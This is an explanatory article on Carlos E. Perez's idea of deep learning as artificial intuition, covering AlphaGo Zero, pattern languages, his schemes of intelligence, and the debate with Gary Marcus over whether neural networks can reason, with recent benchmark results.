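# Carlos E. Perez on artificial intuition, general intelligence and AI risk

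## Deep learning as a form of intuition

Carlos E. Perez is a software architect who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. He publishes essays in Intuition Machine, a publication on Medium, and long threads on X as @IntuitMachine. His central idea is that deep learning is a machine form of intuition. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, engineers train many-layered artificial neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Perez has since moved on to theories of general intelligence, of language models and of what might make AI dangerous.

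Perez came to the subject from industry. He has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Massachusetts and US patents in expert systems and social networks, according to the notes to The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 187 Carlos Perez on A Pattern Language for Generative AI*, a podcast episode of June 2023. Expert systems apply hand-written rules, a kind of AI to which he later gave a lesser role. He self-published two books in 2017. *Artificial Intuition* sets out his theory, and Intuition Machine's *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* applies it to business, where Perez thought it was still far from obvious how to turn impressive technology into revenue. Later titles include *Artificial Empathy* and, in 2023, *A Pattern Language for Generative AI*. Readers complained that the books were badly edited, though one still found insight in them, and the podcast's host, Jim Rutt, told Perez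 that *Artificial Intuition* had stuck with him.

### The fast half of thought

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this over small random batches of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Nobody tells the network what a cat looks like, and the trained weights do not read as a list of rules.

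The other half of the comparison is dual-process theory, the view in psychology that people think both by fast intuition and by slow deliberation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who made the theory famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, called these System 1 and System 2. Stanford's business school describes a puzzle from a study of language models that shows the difference. Lilies on a lake double in number every day and cover it completely in ten days; when do they cover half? Five comes to mind immediately, but a moment's thought gives nine, since the last doubling takes the lake from half covered to full.

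Perez joined the two ideas in *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017), an essay that the data-science site KDnuggets reposted that February. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.) He argued that classical AI had worked on the logical side of cognition, while deep learning operates on the intuitive side, and that with deep learning "humanity has luckily stumbled upon Artificial Intuition". This claim is narrower than saying that machines can now think, because in his view neural networks supply only the fast half of thought, used for recognising and guessing, and the logical half has to come from somewhere else.

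Others also saw the likeness. In January 2017, according to Fortune (2017), Kahneman said that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1, which he found remarkable because logic is so much easier to program than intuition. Writers at INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, later made the same comparison because trained networks and expert intuition both take long experience to develop, then produce almost instant answers that are hard to explain.

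Perez credits his version to Monica Anderson, an AI researcher who had concluded early on that the field's reductionist habits were leading it astray. In Anderson's account, reductionist methods aim to find the best possible answer, find all the answers, give the same answer every time, finish within a bounded time, and produce simple theories and results that people can inspect. Intuitive methods don't guarantee any of these. She proposed building systems from deliberately unintelligent parts, such as trial and error, table lookup, remembering failures and plain copying, and letting intelligence emerge from the combination. On this view, if the components were themselves intelligent, their intelligence would still need explaining.

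Perez agreed, with a reservation. He wanted every part of a system to act on local information alone, but stochastic gradient descent sends an error measured at the output back through the entire network. He expected modular designs to make this less necessary. So far that has not happened on any scale that matters. Developers still send the error back through all the layers when they train large language models, the networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and write.

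In *Artificial Intuition*, Perez starts from Kahneman's two kinds of thinking. The table of contents on the sales page shows the order of the argument. The first chapter, "Our Cognitive Stack", has sections on the variety of human intelligences, on learning by intuition and on "Natural Stupidity". The next opens with the limits of rationality and closes with a section called "Intuition Demolishes Logic". The case for machine intuition therefore rests on the claim that people reason less than they suppose. Perez made the same claim in a thread on X about the "lazy brain", writing that people act first and reason only if they must. The book comes back to logic near the end, in a chapter on conversation that begins with "Coordinating Rationality and Intuition". The last chapter is on human-compatible AI. The *Playbook* keeps much of this structure, with advice on business models, data and hiring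 in the middle.

### A worked case: AlphaGo Zero

Both books have a section on AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in October 2017. It plays Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. The program is the best available test of the thesis because its two halves can be separated cleanly. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had studied human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero instead began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

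A single neural network takes the positions of the stones on the board as input and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, in effect a guess at what a strong player would do, and the second is a value v, an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores possible continuations, at each step following the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable, and turns to others if those keep leading to bad positions. After many passes, the program plays a move that the search has visited often.

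The network also learns from the search. After each game, training lowers the error (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a term that keeps the weights small, where z is the actual result, v is the network's prediction of it, p is the network's move probabilities and π is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The network thus learns to predict the winner and to guess immediately what the search took many steps to find. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated a champion by 100 games to none.

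Fabrizio Falchi, a researcher at the Italian institute ISTI-CNR, described the original AlphaGo's network estimates as its System 1, or intuition, and the tree search that makes the final decision as its System 2. DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo Zero allow a rough measure of each. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The network alone, playing its first guess with no search, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Trained intuition by itself therefore plays at a professional level, but more than 2,000 points below intuition combined with search.

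The gaps in AlphaGo Zero's play also fit the division between intuition and reasoning. A ladder in Go is a forced chase that can run right across the board. Such a long chain of simple consequences is easy to reason through but hard to take in at a glance. Human beginners learn about ladders early because they can follow them one step at a time, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

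The boundary is less firm than the example first suggests. AlphaGo Zero's network acquired its intuition by imitating the results of its search, so much of its immediate judgement comes from earlier deliberation. A *Playbook* section on AlphaGo Zero has "strange loop" in its title, and the training is a loop in which better guesses improve the search, which then improves the guesses. Human expertise may well grow in the same way. Calling a judgement fast or slow therefore describes how it was made on a given occasion, but gives little indication of whether logic went into it.

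Go also suits the slow half, tree search, unusually well. A commentator in Synced (2017), an AI news outlet, attributed this fit to the player having complete information and a perfect model of what each move will do. To use the same method on Atari video games, researchers would have to supply such a model or build a simulator of the game into the training. Most problems outside games come with neither a model nor a simulator. AlphaGo Zero shows what intuition can do when exact rules are available to test it, but it doesn't show how intuition would be tested in law or medicine.

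BRIK64, a software-verification company, took up this difficulty in *What Artificial Intuition Gets Right* (2026). The company accepts Perez's label and credits him with proposing that the network's intuition guide the search for a solution, and that the result then be translated into formal mathematics and proved. BRIK64, which has a rival product to sell, objects that this leaves one AI checking another. The objection holds if a second network does the checking, but not if the checker is a fixed program that applies the rules of logic. Such a program would determine whether a proof is valid, roughly as the rules of Go determine whether a move is legal.

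### Explanation or name

Some psychologists question the split between two systems. Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, reported on researchers whose findings did not fit the usual picture, in which quick intuition makes illogical mistakes and slow thought corrects them. They found that the fast system can also handle logic, and proposed a "hybrid model" instead. Perez claims that networks judge quickly, from experience and without explicit steps, and that they therefore lack the logical half. If human intuition can be logical, the second claim does not follow from the first and needs separate evidence.

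Some later evidence suggests that deep learning can do more than intuition. In the study with the lilies, the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski was surprised to see what he called System 2-like processing in OpenAI's GPT language models. GPT-3, which had just responded intuitively and failed such a task, then solved it with no retraining and no new connections. Whether deep learning is only a form of intuition has become a more pressing question with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before they answer.

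A columnist in KMWorld's *Artificial intuition* admitted to having first dismissed the phrase, because intuition is so often a terrible guide, before deciding that machine learning might be changing what counts as knowledge. The early doubt deserves more weight than the columnist gave it. Calling a network intuitive tells a newcomer several true things: it learned from examples, it answers fast, it cannot give its reasons and it can be confidently wrong. An explanation would have to show how the weights produce the judgement, or at least which tasks a network will manage and which it will fail. "Intuition" does neither. Appealing to System 1 doesn't help, since it is itself a label for mental processes that psychologists are still trying to explain.

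Anderson's list only partly fits neural networks. They lack transparency, and they guarantee neither the best answer nor a complete set of answers. But a trained network given the same input performs the same calculation each time, unless its operators add randomness, and a single pass through its layers takes a fixed number of steps. Repeatable results and bounded running time were supposed to distinguish the other kind of machine. "Intuition" is best taken as a good description of how networks differed from the rule-based programs of the time, though it is a weak guide to how they later developed.

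### From alchemy to pattern languages

Many of the engineers who build neural networks work by something like intuition, as the networks themselves may. In the introduction to his online book *Deep Learning Patterns*, which Data Science Central republished, Perez compared the field to alchemy, with everybody using a private black-magic method to design networks. He wanted to make it more like chemistry, perhaps even with a periodic table, by using a pattern language, which is a linked set of named problems with their known solutions.

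The form comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted builders to have a shared vocabulary for the reasons behind a design. Programmers borrowed it in the 1990s, most famously in *Design Patterns*, a handbook by four authors known as the Gang of Four. A pattern names a recurring problem, describes its context and the competing considerations, and offers a solution with examples. Perez deliberately kept Alexander's term because "design patterns" would have suggested a mature field, and he could not yet tell which of his entries were good habits and which were fundamental.

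According to an outline from the Architects Research Society's *Deep Learning Architecture and Pattern Language*, his book sorts neural networks by the models they use, how they remember, how they learn and how several of them combine. The scheme rests on a mathematical picture of a learning machine as a system that minimises relative entropy between the data and its internal model. Relative entropy is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x, where P is how often each outcome occurs and Q is the probability the model assigns to it; it falls to zero when the two match. This mathematics is standard machine learning theory, to which Perez added the catalogue.

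In 2023 he applied the method to prompts, the instructions typed into a language model, and this time the model did much of the writing. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he asked GPT-4 to explain what a pattern language was, then to list ten patterns for prompting, then ten more, until it began to repeat itself at around seventy. He added others he knew, bringing the total to about a hundred. In one of the simplest, the input–output pair, the user shows the model a few plain sentences next to the same sentences in an obscure author's style, and the model rewrites a new sentence to match. Perez found GPT-4's proposed groupings of the patterns pedestrian and replaced them with his own.

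He took the exercise as a sign that GPT-4 could introspect, or report on its own abilities. His best evidence is that the examples worked when he fed them back in, including some that looked impossible to him and one built on "Six Thinking Hats", a technique he had never heard of. But GPT-4 may simply have listed techniques described in its training text, since Six Thinking Hats is a published method of Edward de Bono's with its own Wikipedia article. Perez's other observations support this explanation. GPT-4 reliably recited Alexander's fifteen properties of living things, but when he asked about his own, far less famous scheme of AI capability levels, it got roughly the first two right and made up the rest. A pattern in Alexander's sense also records what has worked repeatedly in practice, and one that a model has just generated has no such record until somebody tests it.

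The format has lasted. Vanderbilt University's *Prompt Patterns* is a similar catalogue, and newer pattern books cover AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Antonio Gulli, an engineer at Google, scheduled a 400-page guide to agent patterns for December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer releases free 400 page guide to agentic AI systems*. The publisher of *Agent Design Patterns*, by the NVIDIA researcher Peter Belcak, complains that people build most agents by trial and error, which is close to what Perez said about neural networks. These works suggest that Perez was right about the need for such catalogues. They don't show that later writers learned from him, since any programmer who knew the Gang of Four could have had the same idea.

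### The claim to have foreseen generative AI

On the sales page for *Artificial Intuition*, Perez now presents it as one of the very few books to have predicted generative AI, the systems that produce text and images on request. He says he wrote about two developments in 2017. The first is the zero-shot ability of language models, which lets them do a task from an instruction alone, with no worked examples. The second is reversible diffusion, the method behind many image generators. A network learns to undo the gradual addition of noise to pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

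This is Perez's own claim, and the table of contents cannot confirm it. No heading mentions zero-shot learning or diffusion. "Artistic Machines" and "Non-Equilibrium Information Dynamics" might cover related topics, but the headings do not show what the text predicted. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already published the diffusion method in 2015, so discussing it two years later would show that Perez recognized the value of a neglected paper more than that he foresaw something unknown.

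The KDnuggets essay is better evidence because its date is certain and its text is public. In it, Perez wrote that deep learning still lacked the building blocks for transfer learning (using skills from one task on another), multitask learning and continuous learning, and that researchers had no solid understanding of learning by prediction. He thought the missing abilities might emerge from existing components, or might depend on a lucky discovery, like the unexpected moving shapes people found in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules. Language models later gained much of the transfer and multitask ability by learning to predict text. Perez had identified the right gaps and allowed that existing methods might fill them, but he concluded that nobody could predict the pace of progress.

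## Levels, dimensions and signs in his account of intelligence

Perez has described intelligence as a ladder of levels, as a space with three dimensions, and as the use of different kinds of signs. Each can be judged by the predictions it allows. A good theory might predict the order in which abilities arrive, or which ones a given machine will lack, even if nobody can predict how fast AI will advance.

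### Ladders

His "Five Capability Levels" began with feed-forward networks, which pass each input through their layers once and keep no record of it. The second level was networks with memory, which use some record of earlier inputs to interpret the present one. The format resembles the five-level "maturity models" that assessors use to grade how well a software organisation runs its projects.

The step from the first level to the second lets us predict that a feed-forward network that sees one frame of a video at a time can report whether a lamp is on but cannot count how often it has flashed, however long engineers train it. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* bases its whole hierarchy on the same principle, that machines at a lower level cannot learn some functions that machines at a higher level can. Other hierarchies use test scores, like the one in SuperDataScience's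 *The Five Levels of AGI*, where a system rises by outperforming a larger share of skilled adults.

Perez later wrote that his map needed a drastic overhaul. It might need one because transformers, the networks behind most language models, fit two of its levels. A transformer's wiring puts it on the first level, since it is feed-forward within a single pass. But it can use a name from fifty pages earlier, because its input includes the text so far, and that ability puts it on the second level.

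In December 2024 Perez proposed another ladder, with six stages of free will. It runs from animals that pursue goals to people who can revise their own values, so it grades self-direction more than skill. He credits the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Robert Kegan. Tomasello, who compares the minds of apes and children, traces agency (the capacity to have goals and act to reach them) through four evolutionary forms. A lizard pursues a goal and adjusts as it goes, a squirrel can also picture a few possible actions before it moves, a great ape understands causes, and humans hold themselves to norms they share with a group. Kegan, who studies how adults develop, holds that they first take over the values of the people around them, may later work out their own, and occasionally learn to question even those.

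Researchers could partly measure the lower stages in a machine. They test animals by moving the food or blocking the usual route, and can test a robot or a program in much the same way. However, machines pass such tests in odd ways. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, examines far more possible futures before each move than a squirrel could, but it has only ever had one goal and cannot drop it.

The upper stages are harder to test. Kegan's colleagues place people using a long interview, which trained raters score for how the person reasons about conflicts and loyalties. A language model has learned from many accounts by people who came to question their upbringing, so it could score highly without having any values to revise. A better test would observe whether a system changes a standing aim on its own initiative, gives a reason, and keeps to the new aim when the old one would bring more reward.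 Even then, the testers would have to rule out a stray instruction or a quirk of training as the cause.

A ladder of levels also implies an order, since each level should be reached only after the ones below it. Language models have not followed that order. They could discuss shared norms fluently before developers gave them any lasting goals, and Perez has considered the possibility of general intelligence without agency. The stages may describe how animals and people develop and still be a poor guide to the sequence in machines.

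### Dimensions

Separate dimensions avoid this problem, because a machine can be far along one and nowhere on another. Perez proposed three in an essay on tracking the progress of deep learning. The psychologist Howard Gardner, known for his theory that people have several distinct intelligences, summarised them in a March 2019 response, *Comment on "Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress"*. In his summary, the autonomous dimension covers the adaptive intelligence of living organisms, the computational dimension covers decision-making in both computers and people, and the social dimension covers the tools for dealing with others, such as language, conventions and culture.

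The figure that illustrates them comes from *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017). A morphospace is a map used in biology, in which each axis is a trait and each organism is a point. This one also includes robots and software alongside organisms such as bacteria and bees, and its axes are kinds of complexity. Complexity is defined as C = I(whole) − ΣI(part), the information a system generates as a whole minus the total its parts would generate separately. A system whose parts don't interact scores zero, and the score rises as the parts become more coordinated. The autonomous axis measures the complexity of the system that lets an organism or robot regulate itself and react to its surroundings. The computational axis measures the complexity of the system that integrates information to perform cognitive tasks.

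Humans are in one corner of the map, highest on every axis. AlphaGo, Apple's assistant Siri and IBM's question-answering system Watson are high on computation and low on the other two axes. These placements are judgements of relative position, not results of the formula. Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues listed candidate measures for each axis in the 2023 journal version, also titled *The Morphospace of Consciousness*. They acknowledged that the algorithm for the most prominent measure of computational complexity is intractable for realistic biological or artificial systems, so researchers must rely on approximations and related measures.

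The social axis has another drawback for tracking deep learning, because it measures a whole population and so gives no score for a single network. Arsiwalla and colleagues noticed that the middle of the map was almost empty and took this as a sign of the kinds of machine to come. Language models that converse, follow conventions and work across many fields arguably fill some of the gap, but without scores nobody can say how much.

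Perez influenced Arsiwalla and colleagues in turn. In a footnote, they thank him for pointing out the connection with Gardner's intelligences and refer readers to his *Playbook*. But they do not assign the intelligences to the axes as he did.

| Gardner's intelligence | Perez's axis | Axis in Arsiwalla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Computational | Computational |
| Spatial | Computational | Autonomous |
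| Linguistic | Social | Computational |
| Musical | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Interpersonal (understanding others) | Autonomous | Social |
| Intrapersonal (understanding oneself) | Social | Social |
| Naturalistic | Autonomous | Social and computational |

The two versions differ on half the rows. Gardner would have put both language and music under computation, so he disagrees with Perez about both. The choice affects what the scheme predicts. A network that learns to write fluently has advanced socially by Perez's assignment, but computationally by the other two, so someone who knew only that a machine was strong in computation and weak socially could not tell whether to expect good prose from it.

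Gardner's main objection is that the three forms may confuse function (what a system is trying to accomplish) with mechanism (how it does so). He gives the example of decision-making, which Perez counts as computational. Gardner likens the computational form to manipulating symbols, but a neural network can also make decisions, even when an observer would assume that symbols were involved. A system can also adapt without being a neural network. Gardner asks how anyone would determine which of the three forms was at work.

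Arsiwalla and colleagues partly answer this in the original paper. They separate the autonomous and computational axes by task rather than by what the system is made of, which is why AlphaGo, built on neural networks, can rank high on the computational axis. That axis includes logical deduction, and deep learning systems cluster along it, but Perez's theory of artificial intuition treats logic as the half of thought that neural networks lack. The two ideas are compatible only if the axis describes the problems a machine solves and "intuition" describes how it solves them. On this reading, the dimensions are a checklist of abilities to test, but they give no reason to expect a particular design to have any of them.

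### Signs

Perez looked to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) for a fuller theory of how meaning arises. Peirce was a founder of semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to mean something to an interpreter. He distinguished three ways in which a sign can stand for its object. An icon resembles its object, as a map resembles a coastline. An index has a real connection with its object, as smoke has with fire. A symbol stands for its object only by agreement, as a flag stands for a country.

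Perez had compared deep learning to alchemy, and he thought Peirce could supply the theory it needed. Unlike classical AI, which started with symbols whose meanings programmers had fixed, a neural network starts with no symbols and must progress from recognizing resemblances to using words. Peirce's kinds of sign suggest that it could first sort pictures by resemblance, then learn which things go together, and then use conventions.

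Perez's defence of metaphor in network design also fits Peirce's scheme, which counts metaphor as a kind of icon. Engineers call one part of a transformer "attention", a metaphor for taking a weighted average of information from other words. A metaphor like this can suggest what to build, but engineers still have to build it and test whether it works. Calling a network's internal patterns icons or indices can also suggest designs, which would need the same testing.

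The step to symbols is the difficult one. In a thread on X, Perez agreed with Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind that symbols arise from intentional behaviour that people share. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), their paper, starts from Peirce's point that a symbol means something to someone. If so, no component of a machine is a symbol by itself, and researchers should study how the whole system handles conventions. It may learn an existing convention, invent one, fit it in with others, change it for a purpose, or explain the reasoning in which it appears. A system can do each of these more or less well, so symbol use is a matter of degree rather than something a machine either has or lacks.

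By these standards the language models of the time were mainly good learners. A large model could correctly conjugate a new verb after reading its definition. Models also had some success when asked for a concept uniting unlike things, such as particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, which all involve strings. But Santoro and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately changing a meaning to propose a better definition. They named three results that would be stronger evidence of the ability to invent conventions. A model might coin a term to make its own explanation clearer, a team of agents might develop a vocabulary that hides its strategy from opponents, or a model might construct a new mathematical concept to prove something. This is the most testable part of the theory of signs because researchers can look for all three results, though the tests come from DeepMind, not Perez.

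The social side of the argument draws again on Tomasello, who holds that people must be able to reconcile different perspectives before they can manage conventions. Santoro and colleagues expected machines to become fluent with symbols through immersion in human social life. In one experiment they describe, a player in a virtual playroom set a task, such as taking a blue duck to the bedroom, and another player carried it out. Artificial agents learned to take part by imitating more than 600,000 episodes of play between people.

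However, Santoro and colleagues also recommend learning from huge datasets of recorded human behaviour, and the text of the internet is one such record. A model that learns language only by reading therefore supports the theory as well as one that learns by interacting with others. The claim about shared intention would be easier to refute, and more useful, if it predicted that agents with social experience will invent and revise terms better than models that have only read the same amount.

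In *Peirce and Generative AI*, a book chapter that she posted online by February 2025, the philosopher Catherine Legg uses Peirce to argue that there are limits to what language models can mean. She argues that their engineers have captured a form of symbol but not the other two kinds of sign, indices and icons. Without indices, a model has no connection to particular things in the world that could show it to be wrong, and without icons, it is not constrained by structure, above all logical structure. Like the DeepMind group, she thinks meaning needs a community, but she adds that its members must act in a shared environment and receive feedback from it. If she is right, language models break the sequence from icon to symbol, much as they break the sequence of the stages of free will.

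A member of a mailing list for Peirce scholars objected that a language model is a diagram of language, and therefore an icon rather than fully symbolic. The member added that AI coding agents write programs that run and change things in the world. In a reply that Gary Richmond (2025) forwarded to the list, Legg answered that some parts of a true icon's structure force others to be a certain way, whereas a language model only captures the fact that a statement and its negation rarely occur together. She also argued that code tested only later is not fully coupled to the world, whereas a person who saw a yellow chair turn into a yellow snake would react and revise their beliefs immediately.

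Two people who know Peirce well classify the same machine in nearly opposite ways, so the labels alone are not enough to predict what it will do. Legg's point about feedback is more useful because it identifies a condition that engineers can change. Coding agents now run what they have written, read the error message and try again, many times within one task. This gives them feedback, but only through the tools that developers connect. Similarly, a fixed proof checker can impose logical structure from outside. Her account works best for a model that has only its training text. Such a model should describe a town fluently but be unable to detect that the main road closed this morning. If it is connected to a live map, her argument no longer gives a reason to expect that mistake.

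## Whether neural networks can reason

In his theory of artificial intuition, Perez assigns the fast part of thinking to neural networks and expects the logical part to come from something else. The psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University reached a similar conclusion in January 2018, and Perez attacked him for it. Since then, AI systems have proved difficult theorems while still miscounting objects in pictures.

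### Ten concerns about deep learning

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten concerns, three of them about how networks learn. Networks need enormous amounts of data, whereas a person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether a friend has one. What networks learn also transfers poorly to new situations. A program trained on the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, failed when researchers changed the paddle's height. Finally, networks depend on a stable world, which makes them better suited to Go than to politics or economics.

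Four more are about what networks can represent. Marcus argued that they treat a sentence as a flat string of words, although clauses sit inside other clauses, and that they are bad at inferring what a text implies but does not state. Engineers cannot easily give them existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws. Networks also learn correlations without causes. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it cannot as easily learn that growing up causes both.

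The remaining three are practical. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it gave a particular answer. Users cannot fully trust its answers, since networks have classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. And engineers struggle to build dependable products from components with no guarantees.

Marcus traced many of these problems to a weakness he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks returned even numbers correctly, including some new ones, but failed on every odd number. For example, a network given 15 returned 14.

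The network was trained on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always off. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights attached to that input never changed. The network also learned to keep the output for the last digit off. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it copied the first three digits and put 0 at the end, producing 1110, or 14. Adding more units or layers did not help.

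This result is good evidence that networks need suitable built-in assumptions or broader data, but weaker evidence that they cannot follow rules. Every even number fits both the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy the number but end in 0", so the training data favours neither. People prefer plain copying because it is simpler. An engineer could give a network the same preference by making it use the same weights for every digit, and it would then copy odd numbers too. Marcus accepted that a design of this kind, called convolution, lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, but he did not think it was a general solution.

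Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many", comparing it to a power screwdriver for somebody who also needs hammers and wrenches. His main proposal was to combine networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic programs, which are good at inference and abstraction. He also wanted researchers to learn from child psychology and to set harder tests, such as having a robot assemble furniture from the instructions.

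### The replies

Perez replied in an essay called *The Boogeyman Argument*, part of which attacks Marcus's motives. That part does not answer the ten concerns, because Marcus's motives have no effect on whether a network turns 15 into 14. Perez also shared some of these concerns, including the one about transfer, and Marcus's hybrid of perception and symbolic inference is close to Perez's division between intuition and logic.

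Others answered Marcus on the substance within days. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation. Dietterich said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. His reply addresses the complaint about flat strings of words, since an internal representation can contain structure that the input doesn't show.

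Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. This was not quite fair, because Marcus had discussed learning without labels and predicted that systems would still need a lot of data. Language models have since supported part of each man's view, because they learn from unlabelled text but need vast quantities of it.

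Some of the concerns are also out of date. Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but a chatbot can now use "schmister" correctly as soon as somebody defines it. He nevertheless kept his general position in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), which reviewed an article of his from 2022 claim by claim. He acknowledged immense progress but held that scaling, the use of ever larger networks and more data, had not solved the underlying problems. He counted AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning, as a sign that hybrids were promising. However, Marcus was assessing his own claims, and several that he marked "still true" are hard to refute, such as the claim that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language.

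### Hard proofs and easy questions

The best evidence that networks can reason now comes from mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a formal version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself in November 2026. The formal version is in Lean, a language in which a fixed program checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic and rejects text that merely resembles a proof. Marcus wrote in 2012, and repeated in 2018, that deep learning had no obvious way of performing logical inferences.

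He could reply that Lean is a symbolic program, so a network working with Lean is the hybrid he asked for. But Lean only does the checking. It rejects invalid steps without proposing better ones, so the network still has to find a proof among an enormous number of possible steps.

Kelly and colleagues at Google provide the evidence on the other side. They wanted questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They began with questions that at least one model had failed, and built a family around each by writing variants with different names, layouts or details but the same task. At least one model had to fail each variant too. They then dropped families if fewer than three in four people had answered the original question correctly, if the questions proved ambiguous, or if a reference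 answer was wrong. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the usual measure of accuracy is c/6. The stricter measure is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct, which is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 1/3. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all sixteen picked answers are correct.

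The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the family measure. All five could solve at least one question in every family. In most families where a leading model failed, only one question gave it trouble, and failing that question was a poor predictor of how the model would do on the other three. But models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while there were few errors on the other three.

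The exam does not show that people are more reliable than models. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but nobody tested them repeatedly on the variants. At that accuracy, if their mistakes were independent, they would get sixteen answers in a row right only about one time in five. The questions also come from a search for problems that models get wrong, so the failure rates do not apply to everyday use.

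Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers, though images accompany 58% of the questions, so more than half gave an opportunity for such errors. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The leading models' results on these questions are close to the reverse of what Marcus and Perez had both expected, which was that networks would be strong at perception and weak at logic.

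*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), an earlier test, found a much larger gap in vision. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 visual problems (about 11%), whereas three people averaged 96%. The people correctly counted the loops in all five tangles, while no model did so for any of them. Newer models may do better, but the result makes it hard to attribute the visual failures in Humanity's First Exam to a few badly drawn pictures.

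Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning each model did before answering. When they reduced it for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. This supports Perez's distinction between quick judgement and worked steps. But the same kind of network produced both, and the models had no outside tools. This evidence suggests that networks can do much of the logical reasoning themselves if developers train them to work through problems and let them reason enough before answering.

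Some failures still resemble those Marcus described. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved a well-known puzzle instead or accepted a false premise, much as the 1997 networks kept to the numbers in their training data. Smaller models sometimes derived the correct result and then wrote down a different one, so the written steps do not always determine the answer.

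The proofs and the exam results are compatible because they reflect different standards of success. A mathematician using Lean can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes, so occasional success is enough. The family measure counts a single failure against the model. Together, the results suggest that networks can reason, sometimes better than any person has, but that nobody should assume an answer is right just because the same model solved a harder problem.

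### Perez on reasoning models

Perez had come to a favourable view of machine reasoning before most of this evidence existed. In threads on X in early 2025, he compared prompting an ordinary language model to writing a step-by-step program, and prompting a reasoning model to writing a declarative query, which states the desired result and leaves the method open. For example, a user might tell an ordinary model to list flights, remove those that land after noon and compare the prices of the rest, but would only need to ask a reasoning model for the cheapest flight that lands before noon.

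The comparison is good practical advice and makes prompt patterns that spell out a procedure less necessary, but it suggests more certainty than users get. A database has to return exactly the records that match the query, however it searches. A reasoning model also chooses its own method, but it may skip a flight or misread a time, so the user still has to check the result.

Hallucination is the confident statement of something false, and Perez observed that people do not know when they are doing it either. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such errors prove that a machine cannot think, because people sincerely report things that never happened. But the errors can still do harm, so users need to know how often a model is wrong and whether it sounds less sure when it is. Kelly and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in wrong answers and found them in 39% of the failures they labelled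 for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the models hedge less often when they are right, which they would have to do for doubt to be a useful warning.

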